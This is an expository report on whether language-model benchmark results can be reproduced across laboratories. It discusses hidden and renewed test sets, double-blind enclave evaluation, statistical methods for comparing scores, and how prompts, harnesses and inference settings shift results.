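A developer can check a suite like this in three increasingly thorough ways. The developer can recompute the score from the stored answers, which takes almost no effort and would reveal an arithmetic mistake. The developer can also regrade the stored answers with a different grader, to see how many points depend on the grading, or rerun the whole test. A hosted model can be retested only while the company keeps that version available, and Google's model in the Stanford run was a preview version.

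Anyone can check Stanford's result by redoing the calculation. But readers have to trust that each developer didn't train on the items, which the developer can't easily prove. A public suite therefore works well for checking whether two laboratories' set-ups give the same model the same score, because contamination affects both scores equally. It works less well for showing which of two models is better, because one may have seen more of the items than the other.

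### Practice questions in public, official questions in secret

AILuminate, a safety test from the industry association MLCommons, has one set of prompts for practice and a hidden set for official results. The prompts are designed to draw dangerous, illegal or undesirable responses from a chatbot. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 categories of hazard. Four concern crime: violent offenses, nonviolent offenses, sex crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. The others are hate, defamation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, breaches of privacy, misuse of intellectual property, sexual material, and specialized advice on subjects such as health or law. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so a chatbot that gives harmful answers only after long persuasion can still get a good grade.

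MLCommons trained several language models to judge whether each reply breaks the written guidelines. People rate a small share of the replies to check the models' accuracy. The system under test then gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard.

The grades are relative. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade indicates that a system presents no more risk than a reference group of accessible models, not that it is free of risk. This makes the grades less sensitive to errors by the grader. Suppose 4% of the reference group's replies and 2% of a new system's replies break the guidelines, and the grader also wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies. The measured rates are then about 5% and 3%. The errors raise the new system's rate by about half, but as a share of the reference group's rate it rises only from 50% to about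 60%. However, a grade also depends on which models are in the reference group, so if MLCommons replaced them with safer ones, an unchanged system could drop a grade. Two laboratories comparing AILuminate grades therefore need the same reference results as well as the same prompts and grader.

Some imprecision remains in any case. MLCommons warns of "considerable variance" between the results and a system's actual behavior, because its prompts are a small sample of the unlimited possible prompts and because automatic graders are noisy when the criteria are subjective.

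Developers can work with the practice prompts in advance. Under a policy MLCommons announced in 2025, they get a practice test and notice before their systems appear in the official results. This helps them find faults in their set-up, but it also gives them time to train the model to refuse prompts of that type. If the practice and official sets are equally difficult, a much better practice result would suggest that the developer had trained on the practice prompts. Developers can't repeat the official test or look up a hidden prompt to argue that the grader misjudged the reply.

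Everyone has to trust MLCommons to keep the prompts secret, grade properly and find its own faulty items. Its working group was open to anyone, and its board includes large and small companies. Ghosh and colleagues include employees of NVIDIA, Meta and Google, who know the systems well but whose employers also develop models that such a test can grade.

Hiding test items protects against contamination only if the items are new. BALSAM, a test of Arabic language abilities, has 78 tasks and about 52,000 examples, and uses blind test sets to guard against contamination. According to *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2025), much of this material comes from existing collections, such as TruthfulQA, and the newly developed datasets contribute 1,755 prompts, or about 3%. A model may have seen the originals of many of the other examples, although translation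 into Arabic gives some protection.

Hiding the items also doesn't prevent a developer from entering many versions of a model and announcing the best result. Trask and colleagues cite 2025 work by Singh and colleagues, who found that one leading company had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and published the top scorer. If 27 variants were equally good and chance typically moved each one's score by two points, the highest score would be about four points too high. A hidden suite needs either a limit on entries or a rule that every result becomes public.

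The most serious weakness is that testing a model can reveal the hidden questions to its developer. A developer that runs its model as an online service receives every prompt in readable form, starting with the first official test. MLCommons and others can ask the developer to agree by contract not to store the questions. Trask and colleagues argue that such agreements could still fail through an honest mistake, and an outsider would have no way to notice.

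### Renewing the questions

If items lose their value once a model has seen them, publishers can replace them regularly, as examination boards do, and release each set after it has been used. Outsiders can then audit the released items and regrade the old answers, while the next models are tested on questions written after their training ended. Questions about events that haven't happened yet are even safer, but they only test forecasting.

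The difficulty must then stay the same from one edition to the next, or the publisher must measure the change. If the two reference models for NetFault-500 score four points lower on a new edition than on the old one, a new model's 80% on the new edition corresponds to roughly 84% on the old. The conversion is approximate because harder items may lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. The reference models must also have seen neither edition. Otherwise the publisher would mistake contamination of the old items for extra difficulty in the new ones.

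The other problem is the supply of new test items. Programmers fix software every day, so a publisher could collect thousands of fresh SWE-bench tasks cheaply. But people write problem reports and checks for colleagues who can see the rest of the discussion, and OpenAI's audits show that many make poor test items out of that context. OpenAI now prefers tasks that experts write in private, as in its GDPval benchmark, where trained reviewers also grade the solutions. The company concedes that this takes a lot of resources, and a publisher that renews its items has to pay again for each edition.

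A developer can rerun a retired edition in full, but the result is mainly useful for models that finished training before that edition's release. The developer can't rerun the current edition if the publisher keeps it secret. Readers have to trust the publisher to hold the difficulty steady and to keep anyone from seeing the new questions early.

### AITE: bringing the model to the data

NIST's AITE program, run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, opened in July 2026 and tests submitted models on data that NIST keeps private. The road map by NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute an original dataset that is unavailable to others and a meaningful task to perform on it, and they learn how leading models do on their own problem without having to organize a test. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and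 metric. Anyone who accepts the rules can participate, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive.

The road map has four phases. In the first, NIST accepts a very limited number of additional tests and models while it works out how to cooperate with outsiders. It adds a small number in the second phase, concentrating on variety, and a large number in the third. In the fourth, it keeps expanding as new needs arise, with no set limit. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests and full automation, but has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organizations join.

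A public leaderboard will name each model and give the dataset, task, metric, score and measures of uncertainty. Routinely giving intervals is an improvement on the usual launch announcement.

The program started with three tests, all of which ask a model to interpret images:

| Task | Trials | Measure of error | Result for the example model, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the state of a quantum dot, a tiny structure that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
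| Deciding whether software identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) |
| Deciding whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) |

The task sizes come from NIST's *AITE Overview* and the scores from NIST's *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better. In mid-August the only entry was "Example Model 1", an open-source model from the fall of 2025, and there was no sign of further results by early December.

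One model's scores can't produce a ranking, but they still give some idea of the tests. The genetics score averages the rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting. Random guessing would average 0.50, so the example model's 0.56 is worse than chance, and bad luck is unlikely over 10,000 trials. The model may have misread the images systematically, or the set-up may be faulty. A second model's result would help to tell which. In the public safety test, the top of the interval is more than three times the bottom, so the test can only distinguish models whose scores are far apart.

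AITE is still limited as a reference suite for large language models, so its procedure is of more interest here than its content. All three tasks need a model that can process images, and none concerns safety in the sense of AILuminate. NIST also warns in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

A developer can read the published test plan, collect similar images and calculate the same metric in-house, but it can't rerun the official test or examine the items its model got wrong. It has to rely on NIST to run the model correctly and to protect it. NIST has promised to treat submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that isn't secret. Everyone also depends on the data providers, who write the answer key and keep their own copy of the data. A company that supplied both a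 dataset and a model would be tested partly on data for which it had written the answers.

### Earlier plans for a federal testbed

NIST had long been the obvious place for such a facility. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) proposed that NIST test the AI systems that federal agencies buy to serve the public. Agencies would have to submit information on each system, including its purpose, its training data and the people it affects. A team that included engineers, ethicists and lawyers would then decide how to test the system and write a report card on its likely failures and its effects on different groups. Huang opposed a uniform set of tests or metrics because government systems do such different things.

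AITE, the testbed that NIST opened four and a half years later, has little in common with this plan except its location. It takes volunteers, scores every model in a test on the same metric and publishes a leaderboard. A leaderboard makes models easy to compare, but an agency can't use it to find out whether a benefits chatbot treats some applicants unfairly.

An intermediate NIST program, ARIA, was closer to Huang's idea because it tested complete applications in particular situations. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which five organizations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios, TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder, and the testing included red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

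The US government's voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities are a separate matter. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on them in August.

### Keeping both the questions and the model secret

AITE requires developers to trust the tester with their models. Companies are least willing to hand over their most valuable models, and Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) in order to protect a benchmark. They propose putting the model and the questions together where neither owner can see the other's property.

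That place is a *secure enclave*, a protected area inside a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. Each chip also contains a secret key from its manufacturer, with which it signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The two parties use it as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only privilege is that it can switch the enclave off.
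2. Both parties request the signed fingerprint. The software above the chip's own layer is open source, so either of them can rebuild it and confirm that the fingerprints match.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator its questions, each over an encrypted connection. Code runs only after both have approved it.
4. If a party wants to conceal some of its code, the enclave restricts the concealed part to a list of harmless operations, none of which can send data out.
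5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the evaluator and shuts down.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27 the first double-blind evaluation of a commercial model with confidential questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on hidden AILuminate prompts, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it on its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation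 at less than 5%, so the main obstacle is getting two organizations' security teams, lawyers and engineers to accept the arrangement.

The method still requires trust. Trask and colleagues say that the secrets are safe unless the chip's manufacturer and the company providing the computers work together, or somebody finds a flaw in the software. In the pilot, Google both provided the computers and owned the model, so the evaluators' protection against Google depended on the chip makers and on software the evaluators could inspect.

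Google can't repeat the test in-house because it doesn't have the questions, and the evaluators can repeat it only with Google's cooperation. In Trask and colleagues' design, the evaluator receives aggregate results, which makes it hard to follow the International Network's advice to read transcripts for refusals, broken replies and grading mistakes. An evaluator that can't see the weights also can't confirm directly that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. It could put some public questions to both and compare the answers, but since replies vary from one attempt to the next, it would need enough answers to tell a different model from random variation.

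## The statistics of deciding whether two laboratories agree

The number of answers needed depends on how much scores vary for the same model, which they do for three reasons. A suite contains only a sample of the possible questions, and another sample would be a little easier or harder. A model also answers the same question differently from one run to the next. Finally, each laboratory has its own software, prompts and grader, which shift the scores from all its runs in the same direction.

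### Repeatability and reproducibility

The international vocabulary of measurement, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines repeatability as the precision of measurements under "repeatability conditions". In JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, these include the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeated measurements over a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and the procedures may differ too. JCGM says a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which didn't. For a language model, this includes whether the second laboratory reused the first one's code or wrote its own.

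The international standard on the subject is ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*. It treats repeatability and reproducibility as the two extremes of precision, with the least and the most variation, and breaks each result into three parts:

result = general mean + laboratory bias + random error

The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, then has two parts, which *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) writes as

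σ²(reproducibility) = σ²(between laboratories) + σ²(repeatability)

Suppose one laboratory's repeated scores on a suite have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the biases of different laboratories have a standard deviation of 2 points. The reproducibility standard deviation is √(0.8² + 2²), or about 2.2 points, and if two laboratories each run the suite once, their scores will usually be within 6 points of each other. If each laboratory averages ten runs, this range shrinks only to 5.6 points, because averaging doesn't reduce the biases.

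Adding test items does not remove bias, and grading models are one source of it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that disagreement between graders adds an error that more items do not reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in tests of safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices such as the grading model were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

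Comparing two laboratories can show whether they agree, but it shows very little about how much laboratories vary in general, which takes a larger group to estimate. The ISO standard also assumes that every laboratory measures the same object and gets a result on a continuous scale. A percentage over several hundred items is close enough to continuous, but a grade from Poor to Excellent is not. If a developer updates a hosted model between two runs, the runs measure different objects.

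### The error of a single score

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from its long-run average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items that are either right or wrong, where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A laboratory that scores 80.0% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.26 points. Its 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

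The formula assumes that the items are independent. Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic models was 1.9 times the simple one on MGSM, which contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, it was three times the simple one.

Repeated attempts need a longer formula. With K attempts per item,

variance of the score = (variance between items + variance between runs / K) / n

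Only the second term shrinks with more attempts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured both terms in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), giving 16 models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems. Models usually passed or failed a given problem all five times, with mixed results on only about a fifth of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%.

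Zhou and colleagues also checked the effect of treating the 495 attempts as independent items. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for describing performance on these 99 problems.

### Comparing the same items one by one

Suppose laboratory A gets 80.0% for a model on 1,000 items and laboratory B gets 77.5% for the same model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

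SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = √(1.26² + 1.32²) ≈ 1.8 points

The gap of 2.5 points is 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −1.1 to 6.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

But the laboratories used the same items, so they can do better by lining up their results:

| | B marked right | B marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A marked right** | 740 | 60 |
| **A marked wrong** | 35 | 165 |

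The gap comes entirely from the 60 items that only A marked right and the 35 that only B did, since the other 905 had the same result in both laboratories. If the laboratories' set-ups were equivalent, each of those 95 items would be equally likely to be marked right by A alone or by B alone, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 35 would occur about one time in a hundred. McNemar's test is based on this reasoning. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the ordinary large-sample version of the test or the "mid-p" version over the traditional exact one.

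The paired standard error, with b and c for the two kinds of disagreement, is

SE(paired) = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(95 − 0.625) / 1,000 ≈ 1.0 point

The gap is now about 2.6 standard errors, and the 95% interval for the gap is 0.6 to 4.4, so it is very probably real. The scores haven't changed, but the standard error is smaller because hard items are hard in both laboratories, and pairing the results by item cancels that shared difficulty. The laboratories have to exchange item-level results to do this calculation, since their averages aren't enough.

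A real gap could still come from the prompt, the grader or anything else that differs between the laboratories, and the test doesn't identify which. It helps to know how many results change when one laboratory repeats the suite. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. If laboratory A runs the suite twice and gets different results on 90 items, 95 disagreements with B are about what random variation in the answers would produce, and only the uneven split is suspicious. If just 10 items change, the laboratories are treating dozens of items differently. That would be true even if the disagreements had split 48 to 47 and the scores were almost identical.

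Repeating runs helps more in paired comparisons than Zhou and colleagues' results might suggest. They estimated the error of individual scores, which is mostly due to item difficulty, and they used a low temperature. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, variation between runs usually exceeded variation between items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test could detect a difference of 11 points between two typical models. A paired test could detect 8 points, or 2–4 if testers also averaged many attempts. Pairing should remove even more of the variation due to item difficulty when two laboratories test the same model than when two different models are compared.

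Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to make answers vary less, because this changes the model's behavior and can move its average score. It can also increase the variation between items, for example when a question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right.

### Showing that two results match

Suppose the laboratories had used only 100 items and scored 80% and 78%, with six items that only A marked right and four that only B did. The paired standard error is 3.2 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 8 points. The difference is not significant, but the true gap could be 8 points. If "no significant difference" counted as a match, laboratories could match more easily by using fewer items.

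*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the remedy, an *equivalence test*. The testers choose a tolerance and start by assuming that the true gap is at least that large. They then test two claims separately, that A is above B by at least the tolerance and that B is above A by at least as much. If the data rule out both claims at the 5% level, the testers can conclude that the results match to within the tolerance. They can run the same test by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance in both directions. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at one end.

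For the 1,000 items, the 90% interval is 2.5 ± 1.645 × 0.97, or about 0.9 to 4.1 points. The observed gap of 2.5 is within the 3-point tolerance, but the true gap could plausibly be 4, so the laboratories have not shown a match. They haven't shown a mismatch either, because that would require the whole interval to lie beyond 3 points.

A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can come out in four combinations, as Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains. These invented results all use a tolerance of 3 points:

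| Gap (standard error) | 90% interval | Difference found? | Match shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1.0) | −1.1 to 2.1 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 (0.5) | 0.7 to 2.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5 (0.97) | 0.9 to 4.1 | Yes | No |
| 2.0 (3.2) | −3.2 to 7.2 | No | No |

In the second row, the gap is real but too small to matter. For example, *NOLLI*, a set of puzzles in English and Korean, set a tolerance of 10 points between the two languages. All 12 models that it could usefully compare were within that tolerance, though four of them had a detectable gap of at most 4.8 points.

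The conclusion depends on the tolerance, so the tolerance needs a justification. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing it on what people will do with the result. Drug regulators, for instance, accept a generic drug if the 90% confidence interval for its absorption relative to the original lies between 80% and 125%. Lakens suggests that researchers who have no such basis can use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That is poor advice for a reference suite, because laboratories with small budgets would get the widest tolerance.

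Testers should also check in advance that they have planned enough runs to be able to establish equivalence. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) reexamined a comparison of two methods for training image models, with two training runs for each. The methods' average scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test couldn't establish equivalence within 0.01. With so few runs, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even if the methods had been identical, the test would have needed 12 runs of each to have an 80% chance.

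### NIST AI 800-3: these items or all items of the kind

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the items in the suite, from *generalized accuracy*, its accuracy on all items of that kind. Two laboratories that use the same items can compare benchmark accuracy, and the choice of items adds no error to the comparison. If each laboratory writes its own items, they can compare only generalized accuracy, which has wider uncertainty intervals.

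Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that the chance p of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the item's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Item difficulties follow a bell curve centered on zero, the difficulty of a typical item. A language model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of getting a typical item right. Its chance is 50% on an item with a difficulty of 1.4 and 94% on one with a difficulty of −1.4. Hard items lower its chance by more than equally easy items raise it, so if the standard deviation of difficulty is also 1.4, its generalized accuracy is about 75%. The analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the table of right and wrong answers. The method is called "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed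 quantities and the difficulties as random draws from a population.

NIST's *New Report* tested this on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed model produced similar accuracies to simple averaging, so its benefit was in the intervals. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the usual formula gave valid but wide intervals, averaging several attempts per item narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula's intervals were much too wide. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own items but not on the wider population.

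Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had especially high estimated difficulties for the models, and the question writers' own difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the models found the questions. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the penguin problems, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, and the differences between questions were larger. A laboratory should therefore add questions to measure the penguin task more precisely, while extra attempts would help more on the argument task.

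NIST compared language models, not laboratories. An analyst could compare laboratories by adding to the equation a term for each one, like the bias term in the ISO standard.

### When the assumptions fail

NIST claims the narrower intervals only when the statistical model is well specified, meaning that its assumptions fit the data. The first assumption is that the items are a random sample from some population, but benchmark authors rarely draw random samples. Zhou and colleagues, who took the most recent problems from a programming website, call the idea of a wider population an idealization. Others keep only items that current models fail, so an interval for "all items of the kind" describes a population that nobody has defined.

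In its simple form, the equation also assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for every model and in every laboratory. Contamination violates this assumption because it makes particular items easier for one model. The assumption also fails if one laboratory's harness cuts off long answers, because items that need long reasoning become harder in that laboratory only. Knopov and Shvai point out that such an interaction doesn't shrink with more runs, and that variation between runs doesn't reveal it. When there is such an interaction, a gap measured on one set of items may not carry over to another.

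Related items need an extra term for their group, just as they need a larger error in Miller's formula. Attempts can also be related, for example if the hosting company stores a reply and sends it again. There is some evidence against this family of methods. Wang cites two studies from 2024 in which item response theory, a close relative of NIST's approach, worked poorly on language models. He thinks random variation in the models' answers makes it hard to learn much about any single item. But the mixed model lets analysts check some of its assumptions, which simple averaging doesn't. A cautious laboratory would report the results of both methods and investigate if they differ.

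### Agreement on rankings

If one model is truly 1 point better than another, a laboratory that measures the gap with a standard error of 1 point will rank them correctly about 84% of the time. Two flawless laboratories, each using its own items, would therefore disagree about the order roughly a quarter of the time. A reversed order is evidence of a problem only if both laboratories measure precisely enough to distinguish the models.

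In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) use paired tests to build an interval for each model's rank. If 3 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 9 are significantly worse, its interval is 4 to 6. They applied the method to 15 models on MMLU, with 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the ranking was clear. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, several intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The rankings varied more between subjects than between prompts, so two laboratories that choose different subjects are likely to rank similar models differently.

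Overlapping ranks are common. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models were too close to separate. *TraceDance*, a 2026 system that builds tests from records of AI agents at work, ranked nine models on 107 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 was clearly first, but each of the next four could have ranked anywhere from second to fourth or fifth. Another laboratory could put those four in a different order without contradicting the original result.

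### Decisions near a threshold

If each of two laboratories has a probability q of scoring a model at or above the threshold, and their errors are independent, they reach different decisions with probability 2q(1 − q). Take the company that promised extra security for any model that completes at least half of 200 simulated break-ins. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each break-in, two perfectly run tests lead to different decisions about half the time. They differ about 13% of the time if the chance is 55%, and well under 1% of the time if it is 60%.

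The company can reduce the danger by requiring evidence of safety, as an equivalence test requires evidence of agreement. It would skip the extra security only if the data showed that the model's true success rate was below 50%. With 200 attempts, this requires a score of about 44% or less. Two laboratories that measured 49% and 51% would then both decide to add the security. However, the company would often pay for security that a model with a true rate of 47% doesn't need. Laboratories could also still disagree about models that score close to the new threshold of 44%.

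### How many items a suite needs

The number of items needed to detect a gap of size d is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here v is the variance of the item-by-item differences between the two laboratories, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In Miller's example, v is 1/9 and the gap is 3 points, which requires 969 items. He recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. To show that the laboratories agree within a tolerance d when the true gap is zero, the formula uses 1.645 and 1.28 in place of 1.96 and 0.84.

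For the numbers below, we assume one attempt per item and scores around 80%. Where the laboratories share items, we also assume that their results differ on 9.5% of them, as in the example of laboratories A and B.

| Gap or tolerance | Detecting the gap, separate items (per laboratory) | Detecting the gap, shared items | Showing a match, shared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 | 290 | 330 |
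| 3 points | 2,800 | 820 | 900 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 7,400 | 8,100 |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the laboratories agree perfectly, which they rarely do. If the true gap is 1 point, showing a match within 3 points takes about 1,500 items instead of 900.

Many tests of agents are far smaller. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, and even with 100 shared tasks, two laboratories could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points. Wang disagrees with testers who think very hard tasks make up for small numbers because nobody solves them by luck. Wang argues that once models solve some of the tasks, which ones they solve varies much as it does with guessing. The formulas also become unreliable for small suites. Zhou and colleagues cite Bowyer and colleagues (2025), who advise against these standard intervals for tests with fewer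 than a few hundred items.

The imaginary suite NetFault-500 has 350 evaluation items and four attempts at each. If the 9.5% disagreement comes only from random variation between runs, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to a quarter, and two laboratories with the same set-up could usually show a match within 2.4 points. The suite's tolerance of four points is therefore realistic. Showing a match within one point would take about 2,000 evaluation items.

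## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the test

When two laboratories find a real gap between their scores, the direct way to find the cause is to keep the model and the items the same, change one part of the procedure, and measure how far the score moves. Researchers have done this for every stage of a test, from the wording of the prompt to the choice of grader, and their results show which details a suite has to specify.

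### The prompt

A stray space in a prompt slightly changes the probabilities a model assigns to the next word, which can change its answer if two answers are nearly tied. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, for example with typos, paraphrases or line breaks around the prompt. The most damaging typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. A single change altered the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases.

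Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so random variation between runs accounts for some of the difference between versions. They also tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The prompts two laboratories use are more likely to differ in their instructions than in typos.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks from Stanford's HELM. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, while software that searched for better prompts added only another 0.1 points. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 21.0% to 35.3%, but o3 Mini, which reasons without being asked, rose only from 34.0% to 34.7% with its best prompt. On the math problems of GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash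 to 6.5 points ahead. Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, though some of the models' scores were too close to separate.

Most leading models now reason by default, which makes this choice less important. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model tests, found that four popular software packages for GPQA-Diamond use four different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it varied both for OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. Overall rankings can also stay nearly the same when the prompt changes. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the rankings with and without a request for reasoning had a correlation of 0.964, where 1 means an identical order.

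A suite's prompt should therefore state whether the model should reason before answering. Testers who want to measure how good a model is, and not just check whether two laboratories get the same score, can average the model's scores over several wordings of the prompt.

### How the harness reads an answer

The best-known case of a harness changing a score concerns LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard with a harness from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Users noticed that LLaMA's score on MMLU was far below the one Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company ran three versions of the benchmark on the same models. Each version decides in its own way which of the four options the model has chosen:

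- The original code compares the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest. It ignores every other word the model might have produced.
- HELM takes the most probable next word of all. If that isn't the correct letter, the answer is wrong.
- EleutherAI's code, as of January 2023, calculated the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together, and took the highest. The length and phrasing of the options could therefore affect the choice.

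| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's harness ranked Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA, but Falcon-40B was at least six points behind in the other two versions. Adding 15 points to every score would not have corrected the leaderboard, because the weakest model in the table had gained seven points. The prompts also differed slightly, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the scoring rule. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original code.

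*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern on the science questions of ARC. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% when the harness compared the probabilities of the answer texts, and 81.3% when the prompt listed the options and the model chose a letter. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9% with the same change. Averaging MMLU over its 57 subjects instead of its questions also changes the result by several points.

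Newer harnesses still have faults of this kind. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a spread of 56.1 points between set-ups for one Qwen model. In the worst set-up, the chat template (the fixed text that marks who is speaking) didn't match the position where the harness looked for the answer, and the model scored about as well as guessing. The other three set-ups agreed to within two points. The spread was 12.6 points on a Llama model and 1.6 on a Mistral model, so a laboratory that had checked its harness on Mistral alone would have missed the problem. The two reference models of a suite such as NetFault-500 should therefore come from different developers.

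### Sampling settings and the length of answers

Laboratories that agree on the temperature can still use different settings without knowing it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on several *inference engines*, the programs that load a model's weights and generate its answers. They fixed the temperature at zero, but one engine, Ollama, applied a "repetition penalty" by default, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. The penalty is a handicap in mathematics, where the same numbers have to appear in line after line. Switching it off raised GSM8K scores by 11.7 points for a small DeepSeek reasoning model and 1.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but made no difference for Qwen3 4B.

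In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of default settings from the effect of the software itself. They ran three very small models directly and through a standard wrapper that used the same copy of the model in memory. With all settings fixed and no randomness, none of 33 comparisons showed a significant difference. When each program used its own defaults, 19 did. A specification should therefore give a value for every setting, including the ones that should be off.

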